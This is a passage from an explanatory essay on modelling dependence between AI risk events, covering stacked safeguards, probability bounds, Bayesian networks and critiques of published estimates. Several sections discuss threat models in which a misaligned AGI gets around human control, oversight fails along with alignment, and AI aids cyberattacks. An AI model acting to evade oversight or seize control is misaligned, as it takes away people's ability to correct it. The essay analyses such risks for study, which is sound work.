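Other pairs of techniques share fewer weaknesses. In "debate", two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In "representation engineering", researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that these two techniques share only the last weakness on the list.

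The assessment, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, rests on argument rather than experiments. It does not estimate how likely each condition is or how often it would defeat each technique, and two techniques can share a weakness that almost never matters. The comparison is a reasonable guide to which combinations deserve suspicion, but nobody could use it to calculate where the joint failure probability falls between one in ten and one in ten billion.

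The running example illustrates their practical advice that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails for different reasons. Suppose one safeguard fails 80% of the time in a race and 5% of the time otherwise, which is 20% overall. If a second safeguard of the same kind is added, the probability that both fail is 13%. If the second safeguard is instead a cruder one that fails 40% of the time whether or not there is a race, that probability is 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. The cruder safeguard is the better addition even though it fails twice as often on its own.

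### Many routes to disaster

The opposite error affects arguments that AI is dangerous because it could cause disaster in many separate ways. Ten independent routes with a probability of 0.2 each would give an 89% chance of at least one disaster. If all ten depend on the race as L and M do, the chance is 52%.

Adding the marginal probabilities is even less accurate. For the four incidents in the table, the sum is 80%, more than double the correct 35%. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates the probability of each category of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) and then aggregates the estimates. The post argues that covering more kinds of catastrophe should give more confidence in the result. Wider coverage reduces the risk of missing a route, but each added route also adds overlap that must be subtracted.

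Dung describes a sum that avoids double counting. In a commentary on how to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, he proposes adding up separate "destruction stories", each conditional on the earlier ones not having happened. For two incidents:

P(L or M) = P(L) + P(not L) × P(M|not L) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0875 = 0.27

Dung treats such a total as a lower bound because nobody can list every way AI might cause a catastrophe. That holds only if the analyst does the conditioning. The plain sum for L and M is 0.4, which is above the true value, so it is not a lower bound.

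Positive correlation lowers the chance of at least one incident, but raises the expected number if any occur. In the four-incident example, futures with any incident contain 2.3 on average, compared with 1.4 under independence. A society that could recover from one incident might not recover from three in quick succession.

Many risk models combine both structures, with several routes to harm and several safeguards on each route, so the direction of the error is hard to guess. Suppose there are two routes, each with its own two safeguards, and all four safeguards fail in the way described above. The chance that harm gets through on at least one route is 17.8%, but assuming independence gives 7.8%. With six such routes, assuming independence slightly overstates the chance, giving 21.7% instead of 21.1%. An analyst who says that ignoring the correlations "errs on the safe side" in a model like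 this needs to show the calculation.

### When one incident makes another less likely

These errors reverse if the dependence is negative. The most plausible case in AI is a warning incident that leads to stricter rules. Setting the race aside, suppose that L and M still each have a marginal probability of 0.2, but that a loss-of-control incident would come first and prompt governments to restrict access to powerful AI, reducing the probability of M after L to 0.05. For its marginal probability to remain 0.2, M must have a probability of 0.2375 if L does not occur. The probability of both incidents is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 1%, and the probability of at least one is 39%. Assuming independence gives 4% and 36%, which overstates the probability of both and understates the probability of at least one.

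*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes a scenario in which preventing an accident makes a ban on AI less likely. In 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody restricts AI development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the technology had failed in 2030, the disaster might have led to a ban. Better accident prevention therefore lowers both the probability of an early accident and the probability of a later ban. An analyst who changes only the first in the tree will overrate the safeguard.

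The strength of this effect is uncertain. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships and that nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build. But they also note that car crashes kill over a million people a year, and air pollution kills more, without bans on the technology responsible. They think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if no small adjustment to the system would have prevented it.

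Vredenburgh adds a reason to expect early incidents to be weaker warnings when danger builds up gradually across many connected systems. She compares this to banking before a financial crisis. As long as banks that ran short of cash could borrow from others, early failures did not lead to stricter regulation, even though the whole system was becoming more fragile. If AI risk accumulates in the same way, early incidents may be too easy to absorb to serve as warnings.

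A race and a warning effect can also operate together. In the race tree, new rules after a loss-of-control incident might reduce the probability of misuse during a race. The rules would have to cut it from 0.8 to about 0.1 to make L and M independent overall. With any smaller reduction, a loss-of-control incident still raises the probability of misuse, because it is also evidence of a race. So even fairly effective rules may leave L and M positively correlated overall.

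### Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

An analyst who has marginal probabilities but no idea how the events depend on each other can still calculate the highest and lowest possible totals. Fréchet (1935), in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales*, derived the limits for two events:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The upper limit holds because A and B cannot happen together more often than the rarer of them happens. The lower limit comes from the formula for the probability of at least one event, which can be rearranged as P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B). Since P(A or B) is at most 1, P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, and it cannot be below zero.

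Putting these limits back into the formula gives the matching ones for "at least one". The largest possible overlap produces the smallest total, which is P(A) + P(B) − min(P(A), P(B)), and that is simply the larger of the two probabilities. The smallest possible overlap produces the largest total, which is the sum of the two or 1, whichever is lower:

max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B))

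For L and M, the probability of both must lie between 0 and 20%, and the probability of at least one between 20% and 40%. Every version of the example falls within these limits, although L and M have the same marginal probabilities in each row:

| How L and M depend on each other | Both | At least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They never happen together | 0% | 40% |
| L prompts stricter rules | 1% | 39% |
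| Independent | 4% | 36% |
| The race is a common cause | 13% | 27% |
| Neither happens without the other | 20% | 20% |

The first and last rows reach these limits, so the limits cannot be narrowed without further information. By the same reasoning, if four events each have a probability of 20%, the probability that all four occur is between 0% and 20%, and the probability that at least one occurs is between 20% and 80%.

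For unlikely events, assuming independence gives a probability near the bottom of the possible range for all of them happening, and near the top of the range for at least one happening. Suppose two events each have a probability of 1%. Independence gives 0.01% for both happening, but the true probability could be 100 times higher. For at least one happening, it gives 1.99%, while the true probability lies between 1% and 2%, so the estimate is too high by a factor of two at most. Wrongly assuming independence is therefore a much more serious mistake when estimating the chance that all of several stacked safeguards fail than when estimating the chance that at least one of a few separate routes leads to disaster.

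The bounds are often too wide to settle a decision. A 2004 report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, reviews bounding methods for analysts who have incomplete information about a dependence. If someone is confident that L and M are positively correlated, the bounds narrow. The probability of both is then between 4%, the value under independence, and 20%. The probability of at least one is between 20% and 36%, which is also the value under independence. The bounds are calculated from the marginal probabilities, so they can be wrong if either 0.2 is wrong.

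### A dispute about four layers of safety

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the probability that AI destroys humanity by asking how humanity could survive. "Destroys" covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of human autonomy, over a period of a few thousand years. They describe four ways to survive:

- technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful;
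- cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity;
- oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that does have the goal of destroying humanity.

The "Swiss cheese" model represents each of four safeguards as a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The probability of destruction is the product of four failure probabilities, each conditional on the failure of every earlier layer. If each layer has a 50% chance of success when all the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. With a 90% chance of success per layer, it falls to 0.01%, and with a 10% chance, it rises to about 66%.

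They also write that each way of surviving faces challenges "structurally independent of challenges to other stories". The multiplication does not depend on this claim, because it uses conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith's chain does. But readers who believe that the obstacles are unrelated have no reason to lower their confidence in oversight after imagining that alignment has failed, so the claim encourages them to enter the same probability they would have given at the start.

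The article gives reasons to lower it. Cappelen and colleagues concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight "overlap to some extent". An AI in strategic conflict with humanity is harder both to align and to control. Human error and unreliable equipment limit oversight, and they also hinder attempts to guarantee alignment. If all four 50% figures were marginal probabilities of failure, Fréchet's bounds would allow the probability that all four fail to be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

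The overlap also affects Cappelen and colleagues' argument that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity can keep the total risk at or below 5% only by believing that alignment or oversight would succeed at least 75% of the time in the remaining futures. If each of these two layers works half the time and they are independent, they just reach 75%. But if the failure of alignment raises the probability that oversight fails from 50% to 75%, the two layers save humanity only 62.5% of the time, and the risk is 0.2 × 0.375 = 7.5%. So the dependence that Cappelen and colleagues play down would strengthen their case for a significant risk.

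Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes the same point and tries to quantify it. He accepts the formula but thinks 50% is too high a probability that oversight succeeds, even for someone with no information. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the best tool for overseeing it will probably be other AI. That works only if the overseeing AI is aligned, so this kind of oversight fails when alignment has failed.

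To turn this into a probability, Grossi uses the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favor any of them. He splits oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that do not, and gives each half of the original 50%. Only the second half survives the failure of alignment, so oversight now has a 25% chance of success and a 75% chance of failure:

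0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

He then separates out a third kind of oversight, banning powerful AI altogether. That kind has already failed by the time the calculation reaches oversight. Only one of the three kinds is left, with a probability of 0.5 / 3, or about 17%, and the risk rises to 10.4%.

The first step raises the estimate from 6.25% to 9.375%, an increase of 50%. Grossi calls it an increase of roughly 33%, which may come from calculating the decrease from 9.375% back to 6.25%. The two steps together raise the estimate by 67%.

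A more serious problem with the argument for these figures is that the 25% does not follow from Grossi's assumptions. If oversight without aligned AI succeeds in 25% of the futures in which both plateaus have failed, it also succeeds in 25% of those where alignment fails only if it is independent of alignment. But Grossi identifies this kind of oversight with the original article's "oversight", which by definition happens only when alignment fails. All of its 25% therefore falls within the half of these futures where alignment fails, so its probability there is 0.25 / 0.5 = 50%. The risk is then unchanged at 6.25%.

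His assumptions also conflict with each other. He says that AI-based oversight works if and only if alignment succeeds, so it has the same probability as alignment, 50%. He also says that it makes up half of all successful oversight. Together, these claims imply that oversight is certain to succeed and humanity is safe, but he began by giving oversight a 50% probability of success.

Even without these contradictions, the principle of indifference would not support any particular number here, because the result depends on how finely someone divides the alternatives. Someone could divide oversight that does not need aligned AI into three kinds, such as human inspectors, shutdown switches and limits on computer chips, and keep AI-based oversight as a single kind. Three of the four kinds could then still work if alignment fails, so oversight would have a 37.5% chance of success and the risk would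 be 7.8%. Dividing AI-based oversight more finely instead would raise the risk toward 12.5%.

Grossi acknowledges in a footnote that the principle is controversial, and he uses this weakness against the original model later in the commentary. He considers adding a fifth layer for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. With a 50% chance of success, this layer halves the risk to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate possibilities, each with a 50% chance, the risk drops to 0.39%. He concludes that no sensible number exists for the extra layer, but the same reasoning applies to his own division of oversight.

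The objection is still partly useful, because the total risk depends on q, the probability that oversight works without help from aligned AI once the plateaus and alignment have failed. With 50% for each of the other three layers, the risk is 0.125 × (1 − q). Readers should not estimate q by counting categories. Those who chose 50% for oversight because they imagined trustworthy AI systems monitoring the others should lower it, but those who were already thinking of human inspectors and shutdown switches don't need to.

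Cappelen and colleagues have published replies to four other commentaries, but not to Grossi's. In their reply to Dung, they agree that their method gives an upper bound on the risk, since humanity might survive in a way they have not listed, but they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. Like Dung's lower bound, their upper bound can fail if they use a marginal probability where the formula requires a conditional one. Leaving out ways to survive makes the estimate too high, but this error can make it too low to be an upper bound.

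Grossi's other examples of dependence do not rely on the principle of indifference and are more persuasive. Suppose a warning incident leads governments to attempt a ban, and funding for AI research mostly disappears. Someone builds a powerful AI anyway, largely by letting it improve itself. Researchers have fallen behind, so their oversight methods are out of date. The attempt at one layer of safety, the ban, has weakened another, oversight.

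The four-layer formula can accommodate this, but the diagram doesn't show it. "The cultural plateau fails" covers both futures in which governments tried a ban that collapsed and futures in which nobody tried one. If oversight fails 70% of the time after a collapsed ban and 50% of the time otherwise, the single number on the branch has to average over the two histories, just as the short tree's numbers average over the race. A tree with a separate branch for each history could also inform the decision whether to attempt a ban.

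## Adding the shared cause to the model

If two pathways depend on each other because they share a cause, the most direct remedy is to put that cause in the model. The race tree already does this for L (loss of control) and M (misuse). The general procedure has three steps:

1. Name the common cause and the states it can take.
2. Place it in the tree before the events it affects.
3. Give each event a probability for each state of the cause.

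For the first step, the cause should be something a person could check without knowing whether any of the harms occurred. One example is "an intense race between AI developers", as long as "intense" is defined, perhaps by how many companies release rival models within a few months of each other. "A dangerous decade for AI" would not work because it is only another way of describing the harms.

The second step goes wrong if the analyst picks a shared consequence instead of a shared cause. Suppose L and M were independent, each with probability 0.2, and that either one would alarm the public. The probability of alarm would be 0.36. Someone who knows only that the public is alarmed should put L at 0.2 / 0.36, or about 0.56. If they then learn of a misuse incident (M), they should return to 0.2, because the misuse already explains the alarm. A tree that split on alarm first would need to include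 this negative dependence in its later branches, even though L and M are independent.

In the third step, the new numbers must average to any marginal probability the analyst already believes. With P(R) = 0.2, P(L|R) = 0.8 and P(L) = 0.2, futures with a race account for 0.16 of the 0.2. The remaining 0.04 must come from the 80% of futures without a race, so P(L|not R) must be 0.05. The check would fail if the analyst had set P(R) at 0.5, because futures with a race would then contribute 0.4 to P(L), twice the stated total. At least one of the three estimates would have to change.

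### Bayesian networks

A tree with many pathways soon becomes too large to draw. A Bayesian network holds the same information in less space. It is a diagram in which arrows connect variables and each variable has a probability table. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows leading into it, and its table lists the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A variable without parents has only marginal probabilities. The arrows cannot form a loop.

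The network for the running example has two arrows, from R to L and from R to M. To find the probability of any complete outcome, multiply one entry from each table:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

This is the network's factorization. For the race it becomes:

P(R, L, M) = P(R) × P(L|R) × P(M|R)

The multiplication rule gives P(M|R and L) as the last factor. In the network, this factor becomes P(M|R) because no arrow runs from L to M. Missing arrows therefore represent the network's independence assumptions, and they are the first thing to check when challenging it.

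A model with one yes-or-no cause and ten pathways needs 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 probabilities, while a full tree over the same 11 variables needs 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047. If one pathway also made another more likely, the analyst would add an arrow between them, and the second pathway's table would grow from two probabilities to four.

The tables grow quickly with the number of causes. An event with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ numbers, so five shared causes would require 32 numbers for each pathway. This is a good reason to include only a few important causes.

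### From a network to a tree and back

We can unfold a network into a tree by ordering the variables so that every cause comes before its effects, splitting on each variable in turn, and copying the probabilities from the tables. Unfolding the race network this way gives the race tree.

A chain event graph removes the repetition in an unfolded tree by merging points that have the same future. *A Separation Theorem for Chain Event Graphs* (2015) calls these points members of the same "position", meaning that the complete future developments from each have the same probability distribution. In the race tree, M is the last split. During a race, M has probability 0.8 whether or not L has happened, so the two points just before M are in the same position. The two points just before M without a race also share a position, as do all eight leaves, since nothing follows them. Merging reduces the diagram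 from 15 points to six. *The R Package stagedtrees for Structural Learning of Stratified Staged Trees* (2020) includes a worked example with the same shape.

With ten pathways instead of two, the tree has 2,048 leaves, but the chain event graph has only 22 points: the root, ten on each side and a common end point. Every point except the end point needs one probability, so the graph uses the same 21 numbers as the network.

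Two points in the tree can have the same probabilities at the next split and still be unsafe to merge. For example, a licensing scheme might make misuse (M) less likely but have no effect on loss of control (L). The split on L would then have the same probabilities with and without the scheme. Merging the two points would remove the record of whether licensing was in force, and the later split on M depends on that.

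A chain event graph also keeps the flexibility that makes trees more general than Bayesian networks. *The curved exponential family of a staged tree* (2020) explains that the underlying trees can have paths of different lengths, and that independence can hold in some branches but not others. If nobody builds a highly capable AI, the path in a tree can end there, whereas a Bayesian network would still have a variable for whether that AI escapes.

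### Observing and preventing

So far, the short tree, which splits only on L and M, has given the same probabilities as the race tree, but the two trees give different estimates of what a policy would achieve.

If the period ends without a loss-of-control incident, developers were probably not racing, so the short tree gives misuse a probability of only 0.0875 after "not L". But if a new safeguard makes loss of control impossible, the absence of an incident is no evidence about whether developers are racing, and the probability of misuse stays at 0.2.

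We can calculate the effect of preventing L by setting its probability to zero at both places where the race tree splits on it and leaving every other number alone. In the network, we delete the arrow into L, fix L at "no" and keep the other tables. If we instead observe that L did not happen, we condition on its absence, which also changes the probability of a race.

| Situation | Race | Misuse | At least one incident |
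| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 27% |
| L turns out not to happen | 0.05 | 0.0875 | 8.75% |
| A safeguard prevents L | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% |
| A treaty halves the chance of a race | 0.1 | 0.125 | 18% |

An analyst who uses the "not L" branch of the short tree to estimate the safeguard's value will expect the safeguard to cut the chance of an incident from 27% to 8.75%. The safeguard actually cuts it only to 20%, so the analyst overestimates the reduction by more than a factor of two.

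An analyst can also make this mistake with a network. A network with a single arrow from L to M, and the short tree's probabilities of 0.65 and 0.0875, exactly matches the joint distribution of the two incidents. Read causally, it implies that preventing L would lower the probability of M to 0.0875. Data on how often L and M occur together cannot show which network is right. The analyst has to justify the arrows with knowledge of how such incidents happen, or with cases in which someone intervened.

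The treaty in the last row of the table lowers P(R) from 0.2 to 0.1:

P(at least one) = 1 − (0.1 × 0.2² + 0.9 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.18

Making a race less likely also halves the probability of both incidents, from 13% to 6.6%. In this model, it reduces the chance of any incident slightly more than completely preventing one of the two kinds would. To get the same result from the short tree, an analyst would have to change all three of its numbers, from 0.2, 0.65 and 0.0875 to 0.125, 0.53 and 0.067, and could not work out the new numbers from that tree alone.

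The calculation assumes that the treaty doesn't change the other tables. If the treaty drove some developers to work in secret, the probability of L might rise above 0.05 even without an open race, and the analyst would have to revise that number too.

### Maps of the AI debate

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) drew one of the most detailed diagrams of how questions about AI risk depend on each other. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), covers how AI might reach high-level machine intelligence, how fast it might then improve, whether trained systems might develop goals of their own, what safety research could do about it, and how things could go wrong. The diagram is in the style of an influence diagram, which extends a Bayesian network to include decisions.

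The answers to many of the early questions affect more than one outcome. For example, progress in computer hardware and a race to build advanced AI each affect both the chance that a misaligned AI seizes power and the chance that humanity loses control gradually. Listing the scenarios separately would hide these links.

MTAIR's software can take probability estimates, but the project's main achievement is the map itself. An arrow in the map shows that information about one question bears on another, which does not necessarily mean that one causes the other. Such arrows are enough for making someone's beliefs consistent, but before using the map to predict a policy's effects, an analyst would have to check that the arrows along the relevant route are causal.

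In *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, Pilditch goes further and fills in every table. The model estimates the probability that a misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes an existential catastrophe. Pilditch, whose expertise is in modeling inference, not AI, borrows the structure of a murder case. The AGI needs a motive (misaligned goals), an opportunity (it can get around human control) and the means (enough power), and somebody has to build it. When all these conditions hold, the model's probability of catastrophe is 95% if people have an incentive to deploy the AGI and 10% if they do not.

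In a method Pilditch calls "structural disentanglement", the modeller finds the unstated propositions that an estimate relies on and gives each its own node in the network. The most important is whether a workable AGI design exists. This node is a parent of motive, means, opportunity and the building of the AGI, so all four become possible together.

Pilditch put the probability of catastrophe at 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. If someone has built an AGI by 2070, the 2070 figure rises to 5.32%. Pilditch got these results by running the network 10,000 times for each year, with inputs drawn from ranges. A hand calculation using the central values in the published tables gives about 1.6% for 2070.

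The shared design has a large effect on the answer. If the conditions were independent but each kept its marginal probability, the answer would be only about 0.5%.

Another dependence has the opposite effect and lowers the risk. If people can see that an AGI has misaligned goals and could escape their control, the model cuts the probability of an incentive to deploy it from 80% to 1%. A model that included the shared design but kept this probability at 80% even when the danger was visible would give a risk of 2.9%, which, by Pilditch's numbers, overstates it by more than three quarters.

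The network omits at least one important dependence. It treats "an AGI is feasible and affordable" and "a viable AGI design exists" as independent and gives each a probability of 65% by 2070, so the probability of both is 42%. But Carlsmith's 65% was the probability that building such systems becomes both possible and affordable, which appears to cover both propositions. Progress in AI research and funding for it would also make both more likely. If the two were always true or false together, the risk would rise from 1.6% to 2.4%.

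Pilditch also overstates the case against multiplying a chain of probabilities, claiming that this implies a single line of cause and effect. In a toy example, there is a 30% chance that an AGI is feasible and an 80% chance that somebody builds it if it is, so the chance that somebody builds it is 24%. Pilditch then adds a 60% chance that there is an incentive to build it. Somebody builds a feasible AGI with probability 90% if there is an incentive and 5% if there is not, and the answer falls to 17%. But these new numbers imply that somebody builds a feasible AGI 56% of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05), not 80%. With 56% in place of 80%, the chain also gives 17%. The multiplication was therefore sound, and adding the incentive was useful because it exposed a bad estimate.

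### SaferAI's method

The organization SaferAI has produced a more practical set of networks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method. They consider trees transparent but less good at handling shared causes, feedback and uncertain probabilities, so they put fragments of trees inside a larger Bayesian network. When several events share a cause, such as an attacker's skill, the analyst can give them a common parent. (If nobody can identify the cause, the paper suggests copulas, which it leaves out of its own example for simplicity.)

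Three kinds of gate combine the steps of an attack:

- **AND:** every step has to succeed. An attacker must get into a system and also run malicious code there.
- **OR:** one success is enough, and the attacker can try every route. They might trick an employee and also look for a flaw in the software.
- **CHOICE:** one success is enough, but choosing one route rules out the others. An attacker who smuggles data out through an insider may not be able to risk sending it over the network as well.

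An OR gate also keeps the tables small. With five possible routes, a full table would need 32 numbers, but the gate needs only the probability that each route succeeds by itself. The standard version adds a "leak" term for unlisted routes. Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep the model simple, but acknowledge that they may have missed some routes.

The price of the gate is an independence assumption. To combine alternative paths, the method calculates:

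P(at least one path succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ)

This is correct only if the paths are independent given whatever the model already holds fixed. Otherwise the method repeats the flat tree's mistake of giving 36% for L or M instead of 27%. It does avoid one common version of the error, because it directly calculates any step that two paths share. For example, an attacker might get into a network with probability 0.5 and then have two independent ways to steal data, each of which succeeds with probability 0.4. Each complete path has probability 0.2, and combining the two as if they were independent gives 36%. The correct answer is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²) = 32%, because both paths fail if the attacker never gets in.

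Murray and colleagues also acknowledge leaving out a dependence between the chance that an attack succeeds and the number of people who attempt it, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. As a simple example, suppose that in half of all futures AI gives attackers little help, so 100 people try and 10% succeed. In the other half it helps a lot, so 300 try and 30% succeed. Multiplying the average number of attackers (200) by the average success rate (20%) gives 40 successful attacks, but the true average is (10 + 90) / 2 = 50.

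### Nine models of cyberattacks

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), uses the method to model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage done.

The shared cause at the top of each network is the capability of the attackers' AI. The models measure this by the hardest task the AI can solve on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Experts estimate the other quantities for several levels of benchmark performance.

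This variable works like the choice between the two bent coins, because a more capable AI can improve an attacker's chances at several steps at once, so successes at those steps tend to occur together.

Experts estimate each step's chance of success given the benchmark score and success at the step just before it, without considering earlier steps separately. This simplification loses nothing if an attacker can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones. But Murray and colleagues note that attackers may use tactics in a different order or repeat them, so it is an approximation. The result resembles a chain like Carlsmith's with one shared cause added. They say it can be used to calculate the overall probability of a successful attack, but not to answer arbitrary questions, such as how success at one tactic changes the chance of success at another.

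In seven of the nine models, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI available in October 2025 than when they had no useful AI. The largest increase was for amateur phishing. The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the estimates implied that AI would hinder the attackers. An AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks would raise the risk further. AI has improved greatly since October 2025, so the estimates for this stronger AI are probably more relevant now.

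The sizes of these increases are much less certain than their direction. Language models playing the part of experts estimated all nine models, but human experts estimated only the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. On that model, the human estimates gave a larger increase in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

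### Evidence that AI capabilities rise together

The cyber models use hacking tests to estimate the effect of AI on other skills, including social engineering, for which the team found no suitable benchmark. This is reasonable if AI systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. The same assumption supports putting "how capable is AI?" near the top of any risk tree.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

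*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reaches a similar result by another method. It finds that a single underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten benchmarks. There are exceptions, such as the correlation of only 0.04 between a coding benchmark and a test of difficult general knowledge in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), although some of that paper's correlations rest on as few as five models.

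Part of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. This is a serious flaw if the question is whether today's best coding model is also today's most persuasive, but it matters less for a risk tree that covers the next 20 years. The main uncertainty in such a tree is how far AI will have advanced by a given date, and differences in overall progress move all the scores together.

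The evidence supports including a shared capability variable but is not enough to estimate the probabilities in its tables. Benchmarks measure what AI systems can do in tests, but the chance that a given rise in capability adds to the risk of a misuse incident also depends on attackers, defenders and access to the AI.

### A proposal for risk thresholds

Several AI developers have promised extra safeguards once a model crosses a stated threshold, such as being able to automate a sophisticated cyberattack. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object that these thresholds rely on yes-or-no cutoffs and vague words like "meaningful". They propose a Bayesian network whose final variable could have states such as low, medium, high and intolerable risk. New evidence about any variable would then update the probabilities of the others.

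Their case study is phishing. It breaks the effect of AI into more convincing messages, better choice of targets, automation and a larger number of attacks. The number of attacks could depend on how easily criminals can get AI tools and how well existing filters work. For each variable, they look for evidence that could inform its table. In one experiment they cite, an AI system that researched its targets and wrote to them persuaded 54% to click a link. Human experts did equally well, while ordinary phishing messages persuaded 12%. The case study illustrates the method and doesn't set a definitive threshold.

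The proposed uses of the network include tracing an outcome back to its likely causes, finding which variable most influences the result, and exploring "what-if" scenarios by entering hypothetical states. The distinction between observing and preventing matters for the what-if scenarios, because Jackson and colleagues want the network to show which defensive measure would reduce risk the most. If the software treats a hypothetical state as an observation, it will also revise the probabilities of that state's causes, and its estimate of the defense's benefit will be too high, as the short tree's estimate is for the safeguard against L. The user has to mark the state as an intervention.

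Jackson and colleagues also note that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, that industry reports may exaggerate a threat to sell protection against it, and that experts often disagree. Somebody also has to review the arrows regularly, as well as the numbers, because attackers keep changing how they use AI.

### Missing causes and feedback loops

A network accounts only for dependence that comes from the causes it includes. Suppose that in half of all races, criminals and careless developers both have access to unusually capable AI, and each of the four incidents from the earlier example has probability 0.95. In the other half, each has probability 0.65. Each incident's average probability across races is still 0.8, so an analyst who includes the race but not the capability of AI will have the right probability table for each incident. But the analyst will calculate an 8.2% probability that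 all four occur, when the correct figure is 9.9%.

To test for a missing cause, the analyst can assume the race is on and ask whether news of a loss-of-control incident would change the probability of misuse. In the original example the probability stays at 0.8, but here it rises to 0.83 because the incident is evidence that the more capable AI is in circulation. If the probability changes, the analyst can add the missing cause or draw an arrow from one incident to the other. The arrow would correct the joint probability, but the model would still give misleading answers about prevention, as the short tree does.

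A race makes a loss-of-control incident more likely, but the incident might lead to rules that slow the race. Drawing arrows for this feedback would create a loop, which a Bayesian network does not allow. A dynamic Bayesian network avoids the loop by copying each variable for every time period, with arrows running only forward in time. Pilditch names this as a next step for the AGI model, which calculates each year separately and does not let events in one year affect the next. SaferAI's models cover a single year, so a network without time periods is easier to defend there.

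A two-period example is enough to show the effect of feedback. The race has probability 0.2 in the first period, and L and M depend on the race in each period as before. If there is a race in the first period, it continues into the second with probability 0.9, or 0.5 if a loss-of-control incident has occurred. If there is no race in the first period, one starts in the second with probability 0.1. This network needs nine numbers, while a full tree for its six variables would need 63.

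In this model, the probability of misuse in the second period is 19.7%. If a safeguard prevents loss of control in the first period, no incident interrupts the race, so the probability of later misuse rises to 24.5%. The probability of loss of control in the second period rises by the same amount, unless the safeguard is still working. A safeguard that works only in the first period reduces the expected number of incidents in that period by 0.2, but reduces the expected number over both periods by only about 0.1.

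## Modelling a correlation whose cause is unknown

An analyst may have good reason to think that two events are correlated without knowing why. The analyst then cannot add a common cause to the tree, but can still add a number for the strength of the dependence. Nuclear engineers have used beta factors and graded levels of dependence for this since the 1970s and 1980s, and statisticians use copulas.

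To compare these methods, suppose an analyst believes that L (loss of control) and M (misuse) each have probability 0.2 and tend to occur together, but has never thought of the race between developers. The correct probabilities from the race tree are 0.13 for both incidents and 0.65 for M given L.

### The beta factor

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common cause failures as multiple failures of components "from shared root causes", such as a manufacturing defect in both a pump and its spare. The beta factor method divides each component's failure probability p into two parts. A share β comes from causes that disable every component at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component at a time. Two components both fail if the shared cause occurs or if each happens to fail by itself:

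P(both) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 under independence. Attributing a tenth of failures to a shared cause therefore makes a double failure about 11 times as likely, and nearly all of the total comes from the first term.

Samanta and Mitra (1981), in *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration*, trace the method to Fleming's work on gas-cooled reactors. Fleming used failure rates. If each of two units fails at rate λ, the probability that both have failed by time t is:

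P(both by time t) = 1 − 2e^(−λt) + e^(−(2 − β)λt)

This subtracts the chance that each unit still works and adds back the chance that both do. Both still work only if neither has failed by itself and the shared cause has not occurred. The rates of the two individual failures and the shared cause add up to 2(1 − β)λ + βλ = (2 − β)λ, which is the rate in the last term. With λt = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the answer is again about 0.0011.

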